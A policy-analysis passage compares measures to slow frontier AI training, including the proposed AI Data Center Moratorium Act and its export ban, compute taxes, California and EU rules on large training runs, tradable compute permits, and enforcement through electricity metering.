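The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March, would restrict American compute more than any other bill. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release and meet other conditions on jobs, electricity bills, the climate, local consent and union labor. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

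The ban covers sites used to develop or run AI at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either has liquid-cooled equipment or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a rack of servers, whatever the site is for, so the ban would probably apply to some scientific supercomputers.

If American compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, a one-year ban would leave it 62 percent lower than without the ban. A worldwide electricity tax of 50 cents would cut compute by at most about half. Frontier training might fall by less, because developers could keep using their existing chips and shift some from serving customers to research.

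The bill also deals with relocation, which none of the electricity tax proposals do. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or large-scale AI work in any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify for the exports at first, since the United States wouldn't have passed those laws yet either. American companies couldn't simply build in Canada, and Nvidia couldn't sell the unwanted chips to foreign rivals. Developers could still use chips already abroad, smuggled chips or Chinese ones, and a long ban would encourage other countries to make their own.

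The bill would cost chipmakers, builders and everyone who uses AI far more than a tax would, and allies would object to losing access to chips. When Sanders introduced it, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

### Rules for large training runs

California and the EU regulate the safety of large models directly instead of making them more expensive, but their rules do little to slow training. California requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, and it requires their developers to test them and reduce those risks. Its requirements apply to any developer that puts such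 a model on the European market, so developers can't avoid them by training elsewhere.

A permit system could both limit compute and reward good safeguards. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can trade. The number of permits a run needs would depend on independent evaluations. For example, a developer with good safeguards might need permits for only 80 percent of the compute it used, and one with poor safeguards for 150 percent. Christoph acknowledges that developers might divide their work to stay below the threshold and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance. The European carbon market also had problems early on, when there were so many permits that their price crashed.

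Any compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rules would cover more developers each time.

The table compares these measures. The delays for the two taxes assume that every country adopts the taxes, the elasticity is 2 and chips are in ample supply.

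| Measure | Effect on frontier training | Ease of escape | Side effects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tax of 1 to 3 cents | Delay of ten days to four weeks | Easy between states, slow between countries | Taxes all other computing | Easy, with utility meters |
| Chip tax of 10 percent | Delay of about ten weeks | Install chips abroad, unless the tax covers worldwide sales | Makes all AI more expensive | Fairly easy, with few sellers |
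| Tax on large training runs | Large if the rate is high | Split runs or copy stronger models | Small for ordinary users | Needs developers' records |
| Moratorium with export ban | Up to a year's delay for each year it lasts | Hard with American chips | Very large | Construction is easy to see, smuggling is not |
| Safety rules for large runs | Little delay, but safer models if the rules work | Hard for companies that sell in the market | Mostly testing and paperwork | Needs skilled auditors |
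| Tradable permits for large runs | As large as the cap allows | Split runs or train in a country without a cap | Could favor rich developers | Needs records and skilled auditors |

Electricity meters could help enforce the last three kinds of rule in the table, even with a tax rate close to zero. At Grok 4's rate of 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, a site that used 310 million kilowatt-hours ran its chips for about 246 million chip-hours. If its operator had declared only 100 million, an inspector would have good reason to ask about the rest. The inspector would still need the developer's records to tell whether the chips were training a model or answering questions.
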